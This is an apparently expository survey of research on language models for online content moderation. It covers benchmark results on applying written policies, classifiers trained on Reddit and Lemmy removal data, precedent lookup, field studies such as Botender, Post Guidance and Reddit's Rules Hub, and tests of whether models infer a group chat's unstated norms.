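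| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best of the other seven | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules a case triggers | 56.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 63.0 | 91.2 |
| Work out how rules affect one another | 55.5 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 37.1 | 86.7 |
| Tell whether there is enough information to decide | 51.7 | 38.6 | 58.6 | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the missing information is supplied | 64.0 | 62.6 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 91.5 |
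| Decide correctly in every version of a case | 30.0 | 28.5 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Lu and colleagues call the relations between rules the main bottleneck. That is true of the smaller models, especially two trained for safety work, which scored below 7 on that task. Training a model to spot harmful material evidently doesn't teach it to apply a policy, since one of the two, LLaVAGuard-7B, recognized rules about visible content better than any other model but could barely identify how one rule modifies another.

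For the three leading models, the table doesn't support the claim. The best of them trailed the human experts by 21.9 points both on the relations between rules and on identifying which rules a case triggers. The gap was much larger when a model had to decide every version of a case correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 35% of cases and the experts in 84%. A model could, for example, rule correctly on an injury photo in a first-aid lesson but get the same photo wrong when the audience changed.

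The models were also poor at recognizing when they needed more information. A system that always asked for more would score about 37 on that task, and Gemini 3.1 scored 38.6. The researchers suspect that leading models force a decision when they should hold back. They base this on a further test in which the models judged the text alone, the image alone and the two together. Where none of these was enough to decide the case, GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.4%. But the models seem to have been inconsistent rather than simply overconfident, because they scored just 16.2% and 8.2% where each of the three was enough, and a model that always rushed to a decision would have done very well on those cases.

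Adding the researchers' own breakdown of the relevant rules to the prompt helped only a little. Scores for judging whether there was enough information rose by at most 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.8. Asking the models to reason before answering had even less effect on most of them, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 4.4 points.

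## Tests of models that learn from a community's past decisions

Written rules leave moderators a lot to decide. Suppose a gardening forum bans advertising and someone writes, "This weedkiller fixed my lawn in a week." Whether the comment counts as advertising depends on how the forum's moderators have treated similar comments, and a model can't learn that from the rule.

Researchers have tried three ways to give a model knowledge of how a particular forum moderates. One is to train it on thousands of the forum's past decisions. Another, for forums with too few decisions, is to use models trained on other communities. The third is to leave the model unchanged and, for each new comment, add the most similar past comments and the moderators' decisions on them to the prompt.

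### Early systems

*Crossmod* (2019) describes a moderation tool for Reddit that pooled the predictions of the 100 subreddit classifiers Chandrasekharan and colleagues had trained.

Four moderators reviewed comments from two subreddits with more than 10 million subscribers each. Crossmod's accuracy was 86%, and the moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged. Yet 98.3% of those comments were still online. If the researchers had scored the tool against the removal record, as most later studies do, nearly all its flags would have counted as mistakes. The comments came from existing threads, which moderators may already have cleaned up, so the 98.3% figure doesn't show that moderators miss almost everything. Crossmod was also used in a community with over 14 million members, according to a University of Illinois talk description.

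Votes from 100 communities can identify what most of Reddit rejects, but they are less useful for a standard that only one forum holds. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues therefore trained classifiers that took account of where a comment appeared (*Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, 2021). Their dataset, NormVio, has about 20,000 removed comments and 32,000 that stayed up, from some 3,200 subreddits. The researchers included a removal only if a moderator had publicly cited a rule, and sorted the rules into nine types, such as incivility, spam and off-topic posts.

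Adding the subreddit's name to the comment substantially improved the classifier's results, and the best version had an F1 of about 0.79. But some of the improvement came from learning how communities label violations. In r/classicwow, a moderator removed a comment calling someone a "stupid idiot" under the civility rule. The classifier labelled the comment harassment without the subreddit's name and incivility with it. Incivility was correct because r/classicwow has no separate harassment rule. Adding the name corrected 154 false alarms for harassment, of which 106 were incivility violations.

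### Small models trained on one community

Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, compared small trained models with much larger prompted ones. They took 10,000 comments from each of 15 popular subreddits in the 2016–17 removal data. Half of the comments had been removed. For each subreddit, they trained three open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on 8,000 of the comments and tested them on the rest. The larger models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Cohere's Command R+, all from 2024. Every model received the subreddit's rules, the comment and the comment before it.

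The best small model, Mistral NeMo, had an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. Most of the difference was in recall, which was 77.7% for Mistral NeMo and 44.7% for GPT-4o. The prompted models had the highest precision in 14 of the 15 subreddits. The trained models' accuracy varied by community, averaging 91% in r/changemyview but only about 60% in r/AskReddit.

The comparison was probably unfair to the prompted large models. The researchers downloaded the rules years after moderators had made the decisions, so these models had to apply rules that may not have existed at the time. The small models had the same rules but could also learn the old standards from the decisions. They may also have learned accidental patterns, a risk that Kim and colleagues raised about models trained on the same removals.

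In a real forum, where removals are rare, Mistral NeMo's higher recall would also come with many more wrong flags. Suppose moderators remove 20 of 1,000 comments. At the average rates in this test, Mistral NeMo would catch about 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 216 others. GPT-4o would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 128. For both models, only about one flag in fifteen would match a removal.

Researchers often compare models on such data with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen removed comment than to a randomly chosen kept one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two removed comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three kept comments score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six possible pairs, and the removed comment scores higher in five of them:

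AUROC = 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83

When removals made up 1% of the test comments, Mistral NeMo had an average AUROC of 0.79 across two subreddits, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o. AUROC doesn't depend on how common removals are, so when removals are rare, a model can score well and still produce too many false alarms for moderators to read.

Zhan and colleagues tried adding two or four past decisions from the same subreddit to the large models' prompts, but this didn't close the gap. It changed the accuracy of the two OpenAI models by less than four points in most cases and sometimes lowered it. However, they picked the examples at random. In the gardening forum, an example might be a removed insult, which wouldn't help a model decide about the weedkiller.

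### Borrowing from other communities

Zhan and colleagues also tested each small model on subreddits other than its own. The best models from other subreddits were 75% accurate on r/IAmA, 65% on r/askscience and 80% on r/movies. They beat the best prompted models on all three, although by only 0.1% on r/movies.

However, these were the best of dozens of combinations, and the researchers picked them using the test results. The average borrowed model scored 64%, 58% and 69%. Similarity in size, description or rules rarely predicted which models would transfer well. The best ones for r/movies, for example, came from r/aww, a forum for cute pictures, and r/nba, a basketball forum. A new forum would therefore need some decisions of its own to find out which model suited it.

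Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, combined several models instead of picking one. They trained models on seven subreddits and weighted each model's vote by how closely a new comment resembled the comments in its subreddit. Suppose the weights for a comment are 0.5 for r/science, 0.3 for r/AskHistorians and 0.2 for r/politics. If the r/science and r/politics models vote to remove it, their combined weight of 0.7 exceeds the 0.5 threshold, so the system recommends removal.

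On 30 subreddits that had contributed no training data, the best version had an F1 of 0.72. A version with five models, each trained on one kind of violation, had an F1 of 0.67, but its scores varied less between subreddits. Models trained on other subreddits usually did worse than a subreddit's own model. On r/changemyview, for example, the mixture had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the subreddit's own model.

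Pooling decisions from similar communities has had mixed results. In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) found that adding r/islam data to a classifier for r/judaism raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68, but adding r/anime data to a different classifier for r/naruto lowered its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.31. Because they also changed the test comments, even the improvements may only mean that the new test was easier. They doubted that a general classifier would work in communities with very specific rules, such as r/science's requirement that research be less than six months old.

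One solution is to give a borrowed model the new community's rules. Samory and colleagues did this with ModQ, a pair of small models that each take a comment and the community's full list of rules, then either select the rule that applies or label the comment acceptable. One model scores the comment against each rule and picks the best match, while the other marks the relevant passage in the rule list. The training software for the second model shuffled and renumbered the rules so that the model couldn't memorize, for example, that rule 3 was usually the answer.

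The researchers trained and tested ModQ on the NormVio data from Reddit and on 40,534 comments from 413 communities on Lemmy. Lemmy publishes its moderation logs, so they could pair each removal with the rules in force at the time. PluRule, by contrast, pairs old comments with the rules of November 2025.

The better ModQ model had an F1 of 0.87 for recognizing acceptable comments on Lemmy and 0.86 on Reddit. On Lemmy, its scores for violations ranged from 0.76 for formatting to 0.97 for publishing personal information. These scores aren't comparable with PluRule scores, because ModQ got credit for choosing a wrong rule of the right type.

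The results also show why pooling decisions across communities matters. A simple word-based classifier, trained separately for each community as a baseline, had an F1 of 0.76 for acceptable comments on Lemmy, where communities had an average of 98 comments in the data. On Reddit, where the average was 22, it did no better than random guessing. ModQ could learn from every community's decisions at once and still apply each one's own rules.

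Samory and colleagues then tested the models on 20 Lemmy communities and 20 rules excluded from training, both small samples. Performance fell, but both ModQ models still outperformed older methods on nearly every kind of violation. A common error was labeling violations as acceptable, and the researchers recommend using ModQ to flag comments for moderators, not to remove them automatically.

### Looking up similar cases

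Looking up precedents requires no training. Software converts each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the past comments with the most similar lists. For the weedkiller comment, it might find five earlier comments praising garden products, three of which moderators had removed as adverts.

Mazzoni and Failla tested this in October 2026 with Jev and Laya, the two systems that pick from a list of answers instead of writing text. They needed to separate the effect of the precedents from that of a shorter list of answers. If a community has eight rules, a system has nine possible answers, including "no rule broken". If it can choose only among the rules in the five precedents, it might have three. Its accuracy could then rise just because it has fewer wrong answers to choose from.

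They therefore ran each system twice with the same complete list of rules and the same possible answers. The second run differed only in including the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. For PluRule, these cases came from the same subreddit. The table shows how often each system gave exactly the right answer, either by naming the right rule or by correctly finding no violation.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
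|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large PluRule communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider PluRule test | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 12.4 points in the six large communities, 5.2 on the wider test and 22.2 on Facebook's policy. Laya's accuracy rose much less on Facebook's policy, barely changed on the wider test and fell slightly in the six communities. The gain from precedents evidently depends on how well a system can use them.

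All of Jev's gain in the six communities came from recognizing violations. It identified the right rule for 62.3% of violating comments, up from 37.1%, while the share of compliant comments it cleared stayed at about 68%. In that test, the researchers drew precedents from the whole dataset except the discussion containing the comment. The overall gain was similar, between 11 and 13 points, when they used a more detailed prompt and drew precedents only from a separate training set.

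The gain may have been smaller on the wider test because there were too few relevant precedents. The five precedents included an example of the right rule for 52% of the pairs involving civility rules, but for only 9% of those involving relevance rules. With the more detailed prompt, accuracy rose by 3.1 points on civility and 1.6 on relevance. It rose by 9.3 points on the large group of rules outside the common categories, where the precedents included the right rule 63% of the time. This is encouraging, because a model is unlikely to have learned a community's unusual rules elsewhere. But accuracy didn't change on rules against low-effort comments, though the test had only 21 such pairs.

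Jev may have been matching cases more than interpreting rules. In another test on Facebook's policy, Mazzoni and Failla removed the rule texts and replaced the policy names with arbitrary codes. Jev could choose only among the codes attached to the five precedents or answer that there was no violation. Its accuracy was 52.5%, slightly higher than the 50.9% it reached with readable names. It could therefore reach this accuracy by finding an old sentence similar to the new one and copying its code, without a description of what the policy prohibited. That may be enough for routine cases, but it would be less useful for comments unlike any that moderators had seen before.

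Jev also output a confidence score with each answer, which could help a forum decide what to send to a moderator. With rules and precedents, 45% of its decisions in the six communities had a score of at least 0.8, and 79.5% of those were right. On the wider test, only 67.6% of its high-confidence decisions were right, so a forum that applied them automatically would get about one in three wrong.

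### What communities reward

Moderators' decisions show what a community won't accept, but less about what it likes, which matters for a system meant to write or recommend posts there. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict what communities like, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and the gaming forum r/2007scape.

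The test used votes as a measure of approval. In each subreddit, half of the sampled comments had scores in the top 5%, and the other half had scores below the 70th percentile. The sample excluded comments in between and any that moderators had removed. The task was to tell the two groups apart.

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking comments by how non-toxic they are | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with the comment being replied to | 0.62 | 0.44 |
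| Gemma 3 4B, trained, with the comment being replied to | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 | 0.72 |

ModernBERT is an encoder, a small model that turns text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing replies. It had the best score in the study, 0.74, while the best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62. The toxicity result was 0.45, slightly below guessing, which shows that avoiding rudeness is not enough to earn a community's approval.

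Goyal and colleagues report that, with a basic prompt, the language models rejected more than 80% of the comments communities valued. They read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often treated short jokes as low-effort and penalized swearing. In gaming forums, it dismissed inside jokes as irrelevant. In expert communities such as r/AskHistorians, it sometimes made the opposite mistake and favoured comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

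The prompt probably explains some of those rejections. The question was whether a comment was in the top 5% by votes, but half the test comments were in that group. A model that took the question literally would start from a 95% chance that the answer was no.

The prompted models also gave only yes-or-no answers, while the encoders gave graded scores. If a system answers only yes or no, its AUROC is the average of the share of valued comments it accepts and the share of other comments it rejects. Its answers can't show that one accepted comment is more likely to be valued than another. The gap between 0.62 and 0.74 therefore probably overstates the benefit of training. On F1, the trained Gemma model was only slightly ahead of GPT-4o.

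The results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that recognizing local preferences requires training on the community in question. ModernBERT's AUROC was 0.73 when they trained it on all the communities together, and only 0.01 higher when they trained it on each one separately. Most of what it learned about popular comments seems to have applied across the 15 subreddits. Separate training helped a simpler model more, raising its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.69.

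Votes are also an imperfect measure of approval. An early comment near the top of a thread gets more votes because more people see it, and people may upvote what is already popular. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, so communities may now reward different things. The newest prompted model was GPT-5-mini, so the study doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

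### Too few decisions, and wrong ones

Training a separate model takes more decisions than most communities have. The small models that Zhan and colleagues tested each learned from about 4,000 removed comments. A forum that gets 1,000 comments a month and removes 2% of them would need almost 17 years to collect that many. Even among Reddit's most popular subreddits, the number of removed comments available for training ranged from about 5,600 to 148,000, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*. Looking up precedents is more practical for a small forum, because one relevant case may be enough, but many of its rules will have no past cases.

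Past decisions also contain mistakes. Ye and colleagues examined 2,000 comments and found that about 2% were ones that moderators had kept but both of the study's classifiers would have removed. Most of these were highly offensive. A model trained on such data learns that some abuse is acceptable. It can also learn to suppress criticism. Moderators of r/halo, a gaming forum, removed a polite comment from someone disappointed with their Halo console, possibly because it criticized a product the forum supports.

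Koshy and colleagues warn that moderators on the same team may also apply a rule differently, so the precedents for a new comment can contradict one another. In r/changemyview, some of the comments that trained models seemed to flag wrongly, such as "!delta rip", misused the forum's award for a persuasive argument. Moderators had left these comments up but removed nearly identical ones in the training data, and Zhan and colleagues judged that the models were right. Moderators can at least notice such a conflict if a tool shows them the precedents behind its recommendation, which a trained model doesn't do.

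Old decisions become misleading when a community changes what it allows. If the gardening forum starts to allow product recommendations, every weedkiller comment it removed becomes a bad precedent. Moderators could delete those cases from the collection, but a trained model would need new examples. A small model that a community runs itself does have the advantage of changing only when the community retrains it. By contrast, GPT-4o's average recall on the 15 subreddits fell from 55.7% to 44.7% between its May and August 2024 versions, although the rules and comments were the same.

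## Field studies of moderators and communities using language models

A few studies have looked at real communities. Such studies can show how a community writes instructions for a model, whether members post differently, and what moderators do with the time they save, which tests against moderators' past decisions can't. Most of the studies were small or short, and the largest tested a tool that matched text patterns rather than using a language model.

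### Rules that moderators bend on purpose

Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky. They spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members, followed moderators' private discussions, and compared the written rules with what moderators did. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation software, ran the study with the research firm ReD Associates.

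All 13 communities had a time or place where they relaxed their written rules, and the researchers concluded that moderators treat rules as "tools, not doctrine". One subreddit banned self-promotion but let members share their projects on "Promo Fridays". A Discord server about UFOs banned spam and personal attacks but had a conflict-resolution channel where members sometimes called each other names for hours. Moderators still removed racist slurs and bullying there.

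Exceptions like these shouldn't be a serious obstacle for a language model, because moderators can write them down. "No self-promotion except on Fridays" is a clear rule, provided the software has access to the current date. It is harder to write instructions for decisions that depend on a moderator's memory or on information from elsewhere.

In one popular subreddit, a long-time user wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. A senior moderator removed the comment because the phrase had started fights there before, but didn't warn the user, who clearly hadn't meant to incite violence. In a forum about gender and identity, a moderator was unsure how to interpret the words "I'm a real woman". The moderator looked up the author's history, found activity in anti-trans communities, and removed both the comment and its author. In PluRule, giving models the rest of the discussion barely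 helped them, but that discussion would not have included the phrase's history in the subreddit or the author's activity in other communities.

Nine moderators also met Jigsaw's product staff and engineers for a two-day workshop. Several independently sketched a tool that would summarize a user's history, including join date, recent posts and earlier penalties. One moderator, from an area prone to natural disasters, wanted AI moderation as a backup in case a hurricane cut off the whole team. Many of the moderators in the study found coaching well-meaning members the most meaningful part of their work. They wanted help with it, such as editable explanations of the rules, but they didn't want to automate it.

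At the workshop, the moderators tried a prototype that scored comments against rules written in plain language. The researchers report that moderators became less wary of AI once they could change the rules and see the effect, although Jigsaw has an obvious interest in that finding. Early tests of the finished tool raised concerns about misuse, so Jigsaw gave it to professional safety teams rather than volunteer moderators like those who had helped design it.

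### Designing a bot together with Botender

Communities often rely on bots that outsiders built, or that only a few technically skilled members can change. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets members of a Discord server write a language model bot's instructions together.

Each of the bot's tasks has a trigger, which describes when the bot should respond, and an action, which describes what it should do. In one research lab's server, for example, a question about the lab's location triggers a reply with the room number and instructions for requesting access. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks each message against the triggers and, if one matches, carries out the corresponding action.

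Members change the bot in four steps:

1. Someone opens a proposal on Botender's website, usually with a draft of a new or edited task. Botender announces the proposal on the server and starts a discussion thread.
2. Botender invents several messages and shows how the bot would answer them under the draft. Members vote each answer good or bad, and Botender saves the cases they vote on.
3. Members edit the draft. Botender reruns the saved cases, so members can see whether fixing one answer has spoiled another, and adds new cases. Whoever made the edit must vote on at least one case before saving it.
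4. Once the draft has three votes in favour, members can put it into effect. Each server can change the number of votes required.

Botender designs test cases to expose ambiguous words, overly narrow wording, and instructions that could harm the community, for instance by discouraging people from taking part. For each kind of problem, one prompt finds a suspect phrase, another writes a message meant to trigger the problem, and a third checks whether the bot's answer shows it. Botender then picks five cases from the results.

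If a draft tells the bot to object to "inappropriate language", Botender might generate a friendly joke with a mild swear word. Members who agreed on the wording might then discover that they disagree about whether the bot should object to the joke.

The researchers first tested these cases on 90 people recruited online. Each person compared five of Botender's cases with five ordinary test cases for the same instructions. Most said Botender's cases revealed more ways to improve the bot. On average, participants also rated disagreement about the bot's answers as more likely in Botender's cases (3.9) than in the ordinary ones (3.2). But they were guessing how other people would react, so their ratings don't show that the cases reveal real disagreements within a community.

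For the field study, 31 people from six servers used Botender for five days. The smallest server was a group of five friends, and the largest was a student organization with 429 members. The researchers paid each participant $100 and required them to create or edit at least one proposal a day. Each group also had to put at least three tasks into effect.

Together, the groups wrote 137 proposals, put 69 tasks into effect and saved 800 test cases, 95% of which Botender generated. Participants said 59% of their edits responded to a specific case and 37% to a general concern. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after its sample replies dismissed people's feelings. Another was divided over a task that mentioned religion, but approved it after the test cases showed the bot handled the subject appropriately.

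Participants gave the bots an average of 6.1 out of 7 for reflecting their community's needs, norms and culture, and 30 of the 31 wanted to keep using Botender. But they had just spent five days building these bots for pay, and those who wanted to continue may not have done so. Some of the activity was also due to the study's minimum requirements.

The study also contains little evidence about enforcing rules. Most of the tasks provided information or entertainment, and the bot could reply to messages but couldn't delete them. In one of the few moderation tasks, the bot responded to angry messages by imitating an old-time cowboy calming his horse. The bot saw one message at a time, along with the name of the channel. It could therefore have applied looser rules in the UFO server's conflict channel, but it couldn't have run Promo Fridays, because it didn't know the day.

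The default requirement of three votes also has very different effects in different servers. In a band's fan server with only three participants, all of them had to agree. In the student organization, three people could change the bot for 429. Only a server's administrators can install Botender, and they decide who else may work on the bot, so Botender makes sharing control easier but doesn't require it.

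### Showing people the rules while they write

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment on Reddit. Two of the four researchers worked for Reddit at the time. Post Guidance checks a draft against a community's rules as the user writes it. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark. If a title doesn't, the tool displays a message and won't let the user submit the post. Some rules only trigger a warning, for example when a draft contains words that suggest a request for technical support.

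Moderators wrote these rules as keyword lists or text patterns. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving people a community's rules early, but not how well a language model would apply them.

The 33 subreddits in the experiment had volunteered or accepted an invitation from Reddit, and each subreddit's moderators had written between 2 and 32 rules. From 24 July to 28 August 2023, 97,616 people started writing a post in one of these subreddits on Reddit's desktop site. Reddit randomly gave about half of these people Post Guidance, and the researchers tracked each person's activity for 28 days.

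| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 | |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 | −13.0% |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 | +5.4% |

People with Post Guidance submitted about 7,000 fewer posts, but about 1,300 more stayed up. The share of submitted posts that stayed up rose from 43% to 53%. The paper reports a 5.8% increase in the number of posts that stayed up, slightly more than its own counts give, with a margin of error from 0.6% to 11.2%. The tool clearly reduced the number of posts that didn't stay up, but its effect on the number that did could be very small.

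AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer posts and comments by users who had Post Guidance, and other users reported their posts 9.4% less often. Moderators have to review reports and many of AutoModerator's removals, so they probably had less to check. But moderators themselves removed about as much as before, with a measured rise of 2.7% that could be due to chance.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Some people gave up when they learned that their post wasn't allowed, while others used the message to work out how to get past the filter, for instance by adding punctuation to a banned word. Someone might also correct a title in good faith and then submit a post that breaks another rule that no text pattern can detect. Without Post Guidance, AutoModerator would have removed that post because of its title, before a moderator had to judge the rest.

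Posts by people with Post Guidance received 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes. Some of the extra comments and upvotes would probably have gone to people without the tool, whose posts were competing for the same readers. If everyone had it, the benefit might be smaller.

Post Guidance didn't make people more active in the community. Those who had it visited on 1.4% fewer days, again a difference that could be chance. Among people who submitted at least one post, those with the tool contributed on 29.5% more days, but this comparison isn't reliable because Post Guidance put some people off posting, and the ones who persisted may have been keener to begin with. The experiment doesn't show how many of the abandoned posts would have been acceptable.

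The researchers propose using language models to extend Post Guidance to rules such as "be kind", though they warn that moderators could lose control as a result. A moderator can predict exactly which titles a question-mark rule will block, but can't predict as precisely how a model will interpret "kind".

### What Reddit and Discord offer communities

Reddit now offers some communities Rules Hub, a tool that uses a language model to enforce their rules. Instead of searching for keywords, it checks whether a post or comment matches what a rule is meant to cover (The Next Web, *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent*, 2026). Reddit had tested the tool in more than 700 communities by August 2026, when it opened it to all new communities.

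According to Reddit's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules the tool enforces automatically. For each rule, they decide whether the tool sends suspected violations to their review queue, filters them (hides them until a moderator has checked them) or removes them. They can preview the results before switching a rule on and read logs afterwards.

Reddit still decides which communities get the tool and which rules it can handle. In September 2026, it extended access to communities that had no AutoModerator settings and to moderators who had recently signed up for early access. In the same update, copied by Releasebot, Reddit said that model improvements might enable some rules that had been off. It promised to contact affected communities first but didn't say whether their moderators would have to agree.

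Android Authority reported that Reddit expected to release Rules Hub more widely later in 2026, but said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. A moderator quoted by the design company ZURB wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. This is one person's experience, and neither The Next Web's report nor Reddit's September update gives accuracy figures that might show whether it is typical.

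Reddit eventually wants to move AutoModerator's enforcement work to Rules Hub, safety filters and a version of Post Guidance that also covers comments. It has said it won't change communities' existing enforcement systems until it has tested the replacements with moderators. Reddit's sitewide systems are separate from these tools. For example, it uses language models to look for suspicious activity from the moment someone creates an account, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*.

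Discord offers its AutoMod filter, training for community moderators, and a peer group for server administrators. Its enforcement page doesn't mention a language model that servers can instruct with their own rules. Administrators who want one can install a third-party bot, as the six servers in the Botender study did.

### Whether a prompt can govern a community

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, a short July 2026 paper by Anna Neumann and colleagues, argues that a community can't govern itself just by putting its rules into a prompt. The paper has no new data, but the field studies are relevant to several of its claims.

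Moderators learn what a rule means by applying it to people and situations they know. Neumann and colleagues argue that if a model applies the rules instead, moderators will lose expertise, know less about their community, and be worse at revising its rules.

Automated tools already carry out most of the volunteers' removals on Reddit, so automation alone doesn't seem to deprive moderators of cases to learn from. But moderators who use keyword filters still have to judge what someone meant. Rules Hub is designed to make some of those judgements for them, so the loss of practice is a more serious concern.

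Post Guidance didn't reduce the number of posts and comments that moderators removed, so they kept much of their practice in that experiment. Botender gave ordinary members some practice too, because they had to judge hundreds of test cases, but those cases were invented and the field study lasted only five days. People would probably lose expertise over months or years, which neither study could have detected.

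Reddit has also introduced a training queue where new moderators practise on real examples from their own subreddit and experienced colleagues can explain difficult decisions. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the launch in March. The queue could preserve some of the expertise that Neumann and colleagues worry about losing, as long as experienced moderators still make enough decisions themselves to have something to teach.

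Another concern is that communities will reword their rules to suit the model, until the guidelines contain only what it can apply. Botender's participants did reword their instructions, but often because they saw from a test case that the instructions were vague. One realized they hadn't been writing "detailed enough descriptions". A human newcomer might have misunderstood the same text. Rewording is useful if the group first decides what it wants and then looks for words that make this clear.

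The danger is greater if a tool can apply only some of a community's rules. If Rules Hub can enforce only two of a community's eight rules, moderators have a reason to rewrite the other six so that the model can apply them. They might also keep the wording but enforce the two automated rules all the time and the rest only when a moderator is free. None of the field studies followed a community long enough to see whether either happens.

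A community that kept its public rules unchanged and wrote a separate prompt for the model would have two rulebooks, and moderators might keep the prompt secret to make it harder to evade. With Botender, members can log in to its website to see the bot's current tasks. Post Guidance's rules are less open, because users see a rule only when their draft triggers it.

Neumann and colleagues also argue that members need a way to challenge moderation decisions and that a model can't be held accountable for them, so models should only assist human moderators. Botender partly meets the need for a way to challenge decisions. It keeps a history of edits and shows the name of the task behind each reply, so members can find the instruction that caused a bad answer and propose a change. But the Botender study didn't test appeals, since the bot couldn't remove anything.

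Post Guidance makes some appeals unnecessary, because people can correct a draft instead of having the post removed. It can also hide mistakes. If a badly written rule blocks an acceptable post, moderators have no removed post to restore and may never hear about the problem unless the author complains.

In Rules Hub, accountability depends on the settings. If moderators send suspected violations to the queue, a person makes each decision, though a busy moderator could just accept the model's recommendations. If they let the model remove posts, a person may get involved only when an author objects, and authors often don't know that their post was removed. In October 2026 Reddit began testing automatic notices for people whose posts moderators had removed by hand without giving a reason. The notices don't give a reason, and the test excludes posts that AutoModerator removed.

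## Experiments in which models must infer a group's unstated norms

Unlike a moderator, who judges other people's posts, an assistant in a group conversation has to write acceptable messages itself, often without anyone telling it what the group expects. If someone writes in a group chat that they have failed their driving test again, one group of friends would respond with sympathy and another with a joke. An assistant that has just joined can learn which response fits only by watching how the members treat each other.

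In several 2026 experiments, researchers hid a group's norm from language models and tested whether the models could infer and follow it.

### Group chats with a hidden norm

For *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) wrote 38 artificial group chats with the help of a language model. In each, the members follow a norm that nobody states. One group answers yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". In another, people don't apologize when someone points out an obvious mistake. A third responds to bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm.

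Each chat has 20 to 34 messages, but only two or three of them demonstrate the norm. The model plays a member of the group and writes a single reply. The last message in the chat invites a reply that will show whether the model has noticed the norm. For example, if the norm is to give one-word answers, the last message is a yes-or-no question.

The researchers tried four prompts. The ordinary one described the group and asked for the next message. Another told the model to reply only to the latest message, which made little difference on average. A third also told it to use the earlier conversation to understand the group's tone, relationships and "local habits". The last told the model that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm, without revealing it.

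Each model wrote three replies to each chat under each prompt, and passed a chat if at least two of the replies followed the norm. The table shows the percentage of chats passed under three of the prompts.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to consider local habits | Told that a norm may exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 47% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 45% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 34% | 47% |
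| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 26% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 29% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 21% | 32% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24% | 21% | 24% |
| Average | 33% | 32% | 46% |

Most of the rise in the average, from 33% to 46%, comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The average for the other six models rose from 30% to 34%. With only 38 chats, each one is worth 2.6 points, so GPT-5.5 improved on just one chat. The paper's counts of changed chats also conflict with its main results for several models. It reports that the hint about a norm corrected Qwen2.5's response in two chats and made it wrong in seven, yet Qwen2.5's score is the same with and without the hint.

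The gains for the two leading models are too large to dismiss in this way. Claude Fable 5 passed 45% of the chats when the prompt mentioned local habits and 82% when it mentioned a norm. It could evidently find the pattern in most of them, but usually didn't treat it as something it ought to follow. During development, the researchers tried telling models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the replies, which could bring scores close to perfect. They left this prompt out of the main results because they wanted to know whether a model would follow the group's example without being told to. An operator who just wants an assistant to fit in could add such an instruction to the system prompt, although the results suggest it would help some models much more than others.

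Gemini models also helped run the experiment. Before the test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered the last message of each candidate chat without seeing the norm demonstrated, and the researchers discarded the chat if the answer already followed the norm. The remaining chats are therefore ones where an assistant's usual manner tends to fail, so the 33% average does not estimate how often assistants fit into ordinary groups. The screening may also have selected chats that Gemini models find especially hard without a hint, which would leave Gemini 3.1 Pro more room to improve.

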